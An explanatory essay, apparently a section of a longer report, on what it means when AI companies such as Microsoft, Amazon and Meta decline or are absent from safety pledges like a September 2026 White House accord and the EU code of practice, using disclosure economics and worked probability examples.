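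The worked example shows how monitoring could turn cheap talk into a costly signal. Suppose again that signing costs 1 and being believed is worth 100, but that a company loses 300 if someone exposes a broken promise. A careless company that plans to break its promise gains 69 on average if the chance of exposure is 10%, so it signs. At 40% it loses 21 on average, so it doesn't. More monitoring changes the company's decision even though the wording of the pledge and the cost of signing stay the same.

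Wang and colleagues' recommendations are more useful than asking for more pledges. They want commitments to specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and they suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing. They also warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

The defence of safety commitments is strongest when the text is precise and the company can't easily rewrite it. The wording of Anthropic's old pledge to pause was public and fairly clear, so critics could accuse the company of abandoning it, but this didn't stop Anthropic from dropping the pledge.

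## What does it mean when a company is missing from a signing or a summit?

A company's absence usually means very little unless outsiders know that it was asked to sign and refused. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the White House accord of September 2026. Neither appears to have explained why, and it isn't publicly known whether they were asked to sign. Their missing signatures are much weaker evidence than Meta's decision in 2025 to announce that it wouldn't sign a European Union code and explain why.

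### The lunch of 29 September

The accord reportedly began as a conversation the week before, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Gold (2026) first reported the story in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, citing a source familiar with the matter.

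Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about principles that the big AI companies could accept before their next meeting with President Trump. He sent a draft round before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support for it. Five people familiar with the meeting gave Politico much the same account, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*. They called Zuckerberg the chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. The sources are anonymous and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two news organisations reported the same account.

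Six people signed for their companies: Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Business Today's *Trump's AI push* listed Sam Altman instead of Brockman. Early lists of signers can be wrong, so it helps to check a second one before drawing conclusions from a missing name.

Most of the people in the room didn't sign. There were more than 30 around the table, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* Hindustan Times reports that those who didn't sign included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella* also lists the heads of the chipmaker Broadcom and the security company Palo Alto Networks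 as guests. Apple did not attend, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

No other company appears to have signed since. Crowell & Moring still counted six companies on 26 October, and the White House met the same six on 3 December.

### What is known and what is guesswork

None of the press accounts gives a reason from Microsoft or Amazon. Stan put both companies in the headline but reported no motive. Asianet Newsable wrote that "the more revealing signals" that week came from what executives "signed, launched, and delayed", but didn't explain what a missing signature revealed.

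That leaves guesswork. Several explanations are plausible, and each has a problem:

- **The text may not have seemed relevant.** It covers companies "training and deploying frontier models", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This could explain why AMD and Broadcom didn't sign. It works less well for Microsoft and Amazon, which both train large models and sell other companies' models too.
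- **There was little time.** Only days passed between the dinner and the lunch, and the accord gives a committee of each company's board a new job. A chief executive might reasonably want to ask the directors first. But Microsoft could have signed in October or November.
- **A competitor wrote it.** The day before the lunch, Zuckerberg launched a business division that will sell AI to companies, which is Microsoft's main market. Google and OpenAI compete with Meta as well, though, and they signed.
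- **Signing carries some legal risk.** The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP, in the article CNA published, that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside". Microsoft has many business customers who might rely on its signature and later complain that it misled them. Google has the same problem.
- **The company disliked the substance.** It may not have wanted an outside auditor, which would be worrying. Or it may have thought the accord too weak to be worth signing. Musk signed it and still described it as "grading each other's homework".

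Microsoft's earlier public statements don't settle the matter. In July its president, Brad Smith, complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, as Stan (2026) reported in *Brad Smith*. He was reacting to sudden export controls on Anthropic and OpenAI, almost 12 weeks before the accord existed. One could argue from his complaint either that Microsoft wouldn't want to sign another vague document or that it would welcome having something in writing.

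Microsoft and Amazon don't object to White House pledges in general. In March 2026 both signed a promise that new data centres wouldn't raise household electricity prices. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) quotes a list of signers that also includes Google, Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, but not Anthropic. Anthropic had made a similar promise of its own in February, so its absence doesn't show that it cared less about electricity bills. By March it was also in an open dispute with the administration, which had just labelled it a supply chain risk, and the government may not have wanted it there.

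The signers' motives are also unclear. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Zuckerberg objected to a proposed national AI regulator in an August phone call with Trump. He reportedly didn't ask Trump to drop the plan, but argued that the regulator's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach. Six weeks later he wrote an accord under which companies police themselves. He may have wanted to make AI safer, to make a regulator seem unnecessary, or both. Microsoft's missing signature can't show much about the company if the six signatures don't show that the companies behind them are careful.

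### When silence is bad news

Under some conditions, outsiders should assume the worst of a company that stays silent. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), each studied sellers who know how good their product is and can either prove it or stay silent, but can't lie.

Suppose outside auditors have examined five AI companies and found zero, one, two, three and four serious faults. Customers know these results but not which company got which. Each company can publish its report or withhold it.

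1. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each has two faults, the average. The companies with zero faults and one fault look worse than they are, so they publish.
2. The three silent companies now have an average of three faults. The company with two publishes.
3. Customers now assume that the last two have 3.5 faults each. The company with three publishes.
4. Only the company with four faults is still silent, and customers can work out why.

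Economists call this unravelling. Companies publish even without a law or penalty, because each wants to avoid being mistaken for a worse one. But unravelling depends on conditions that a signing ceremony may not meet.

**A company's absence is informative only if someone asked it to take part.** In the example, customers know that every company has a report. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that if investors aren't sure whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has none. If outsiders don't know which companies were asked to sign the accord, a company that refused looks the same as one that never received the draft.

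**Signing must do a company little harm.** Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) examines what happens when publishing itself harms a company. Suppose publishing does as much harm as one extra fault. A company with two faults would then do as badly by publishing as by letting customers assume it had three. It has no reason to publish, so customers can no longer tell whether a silent company has two, three or four faults.

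**A company's silence counts against it only if outsiders can check what other companies publish.** If companies could publish false reports undetected, those with faults would claim to have none. Customers would stop believing any of the reports, and a company that published nothing would look no worse than the others.

The accord fails the last condition most clearly. On 29 September the signers stated intentions that nobody could check that day. Business Today points out that companies can choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings, so a careless company could have signed as easily as a careful one. The theory will fit better after 31 December, when each signer should be able to name its auditor. If five do and the sixth says nothing, customers would have reason to be suspicious of that company.

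People may be less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory experiment in which one player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it to another, who then guessed it. Players tended to hide low numbers, which were bad for them, and the guessers didn't lower their guesses enough when a number was hidden. A company with something to hide may therefore benefit from staying silent even when the conditions for unravelling are met.

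### How far to change one's mind

A missing signature is evidence that a company is careless only to the extent that careless companies are more likely than careful ones not to sign. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful companies are asked to sign, and 30 of the careless ones and 20 of the careful ones decline. An outsider who initially thought a company was equally likely to be careless or careful should now put the chance that it is careless at 60% if it declined, because 30 of the 50 companies that declined are careless.

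If nobody asked the company, the probability stays at 50%, because a careful company would have been missing too. Outsiders often don't know whether a company was asked. The table shows a few possibilities, using invented rates because nobody has measured the real ones.

| What the outsider sees | How often a careless company would do this | How often a careful company would | Chance that the company is careless |
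|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asked it, and it declined | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Nobody asked it | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| It didn't sign, and there is an even chance that someone asked it | 65% | 60% | 52% |
| It didn't sign, and there is an 80% chance that someone asked it | 44% | 36% | 55% |
| Someone asked it, and it signed | 70% | 80% | 47% |

Microsoft probably belongs near the fourth row. Nadella was at the lunch where the executives agreed the accord, so he probably knew about the text, but he may not have been asked to sign it. More than 30 people attended and only six signed, so the organisers may have approached just a few of them. Apple is closer to the second or third row.

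The last row shows that a signature should change an outsider's opinion of a company even less than a refusal should, because most companies of both kinds sign. The six signers deserve only slightly more trust than before.

Refusing to sign might even suggest that a company is careful, since a company that takes its promises seriously may be more reluctant to sign a vague text when it can't tell what the text requires. If careful and careless companies were equally common, and 30% of the careful ones declined but only 20% of the careless ones did, the chance that a company that declined was careless would fall to 40%.

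Two absences with the same cause are weaker evidence than two independent refusals. At the rates in the first row, two independent refusals would raise the probability from 50% to 69%. Microsoft is also missing from the reported planners of the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to launch, but its two absences may have the same cause. For example, Microsoft has only recently begun to build its own frontier models, and its rivals may not yet see it as a peer.

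### Refusals that came with reasons

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the voluntary code under the AI Act, is a better test. The EU published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most capable models. The text was public and any developer covered by the Act could sign, so any covered developer that didn't sign had the chance to.

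Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said on LinkedIn on 18 July that the code created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Outsiders can assess this explanation by comparing the code with the Act, and by comparing Meta with companies in a similar position. Google signed, even though it worried publicly that the Act and the code would slow down AI in Europe and objected to parts that might expose trade secrets or depart from copyright law.

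Meta's refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that it didn't want to accept the code's commitments, even though other large companies found them tolerable. It is weaker evidence that Meta is careless, because a company can believe a regulator is overreaching and still test its models thoroughly. The European Commission had offered signers less paperwork and more legal certainty, which Meta gave up by refusing, so a company that only wanted to look responsible would probably have signed.

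xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright chapter was "clearly over-reach". A partial signature like this is more useful than a complete refusal, because it shows where the disagreement lies. If xAI had rejected the whole code, outsiders might have thought it objected to the safety rules. It may still not follow them well, given that it had just released Grok 4 without a model card.

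xAI's choice also makes Meta's refusal more informative. Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, and Kaplan's explanation doesn't make clear why it didn't. It may have objected to that chapter as well, or it may have wanted no part of a code that it considered illegitimate.

In 2025 Microsoft signed the whole code, accepting commitments backed by a law with large fines, and Meta refused them. In 2026 Meta wrote an accord with no penalties, and Microsoft didn't sign it. Meta would seem more willing than Microsoft to accept safety obligations if we looked only at the accord, and less willing if we looked only at the code. The code deserves more weight because its text is longer and more precise, and a regulator can act on it.

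### When safety isn't on the agenda

A company can also attend an event, sign what the host offers and say little about severe risks because the host chose other subjects. This happened to some extent at the last two international AI summits. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, but France called its meeting in February 2025 the "AI Action Summit" and gave more room to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety.

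A list of signatories doesn't show why a government is missing from it. About 60 countries signed the Paris declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address the harder questions about national security, while US Vice President JD Vance used his speech to warn against excessive regulation.

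The host government sets a summit's agenda, so a weak agenda isn't evidence against the companies that attend, though they can still object to it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to give more attention to the risks of fast-moving AI. Anthropic gave up little by saying this, but the criticism was more informative than attendance alone.

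The summit was also the deadline for the safety frameworks promised in Seoul, and METR's December 2025 count still included none from the French company Mistral. The theory of silence works well here because Mistral had agreed to publish, the promise clearly applied to it, and anyone could look for the document. Writing one would have taken modest effort for a company of its size, so ten months of silence after the deadline is evidence that the promise wasn't a priority, and stronger evidence than anything Microsoft did at the White House lunch.

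India hosted the next meeting in February 2026 and called it the "AI Impact Summit". One of its seven working groups was on safe and trusted AI, but the main voluntary commitments that AI companies made there were to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The language testing has some value for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer barely tested. Neither commitment required a company to do anything about biological weapons or loss of control, so outsiders could learn very little about how a company handles those risks from whether it signed.

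One person's absence from a summit can also mean little. Huang cancelled his trip to Delhi shortly before the summit began, but Nvidia sent other executives. Bezos was at the White House, but he may not have been the person to commit Amazon to anything, since he is its founder and executive chair and Andy Jassy runs the company.

| Situation | Example | What outsiders can reasonably infer | What would tell them more |
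|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the room | Apple, September 2026 | Almost nothing | Evidence that it declined an invitation |
| Present but didn't sign | Microsoft and Amazon, September 2026 | A little, if someone asked them to sign | The guest list for the draft, or a stated reason |
| Signed in part | xAI and the EU code, 2025 | Which obligations it objects to | Evidence that it follows the part it signed |
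| Safety missing from the agenda, or a small part of it | Paris 2025 and Delhi 2026 | Something about the host, but little about the companies | What each company said or published on its own |

### Questions to ask first

Four questions help to decide how much a missing name matters. Microsoft's case shows how to use them.

1. **Did anyone invite the company to sign?** Nadella was at the lunch, and Zuckerberg had sent the draft to other executives beforehand. No account shows that Nadella received it or that anyone asked him to sign.
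2. **Does the text apply to the company?** It probably does. Microsoft trains and deploys its own large models, although the accord doesn't define "frontier" and Microsoft could argue that its models aren't advanced enough.
3. **Has the company accepted similar obligations elsewhere?** Microsoft has accepted some. It signed the EU code, whose safety chapter generally expects outside evaluation of the most capable models. In May 2026 it agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test early versions of its models before release, as did Google and xAI, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. It also signed the Dumfries House Principles in December. None of these clearly requires everything in the accord, such as an outside auditor who checks the company's controls and reports to a committee of its board.
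4. **Did the company give a reason?** Microsoft doesn't appear to have given one.

The answers leave a small doubt about Microsoft, which the company could mostly remove without signing anything. It could name an outside auditor by 31 December, the six signers' deadline, and say which directors will read the auditor's report. A large customer could ask Microsoft whether it plans to do this. A refusal to answer would be more informative than the missing signature, because the customer would know that Microsoft had been asked.
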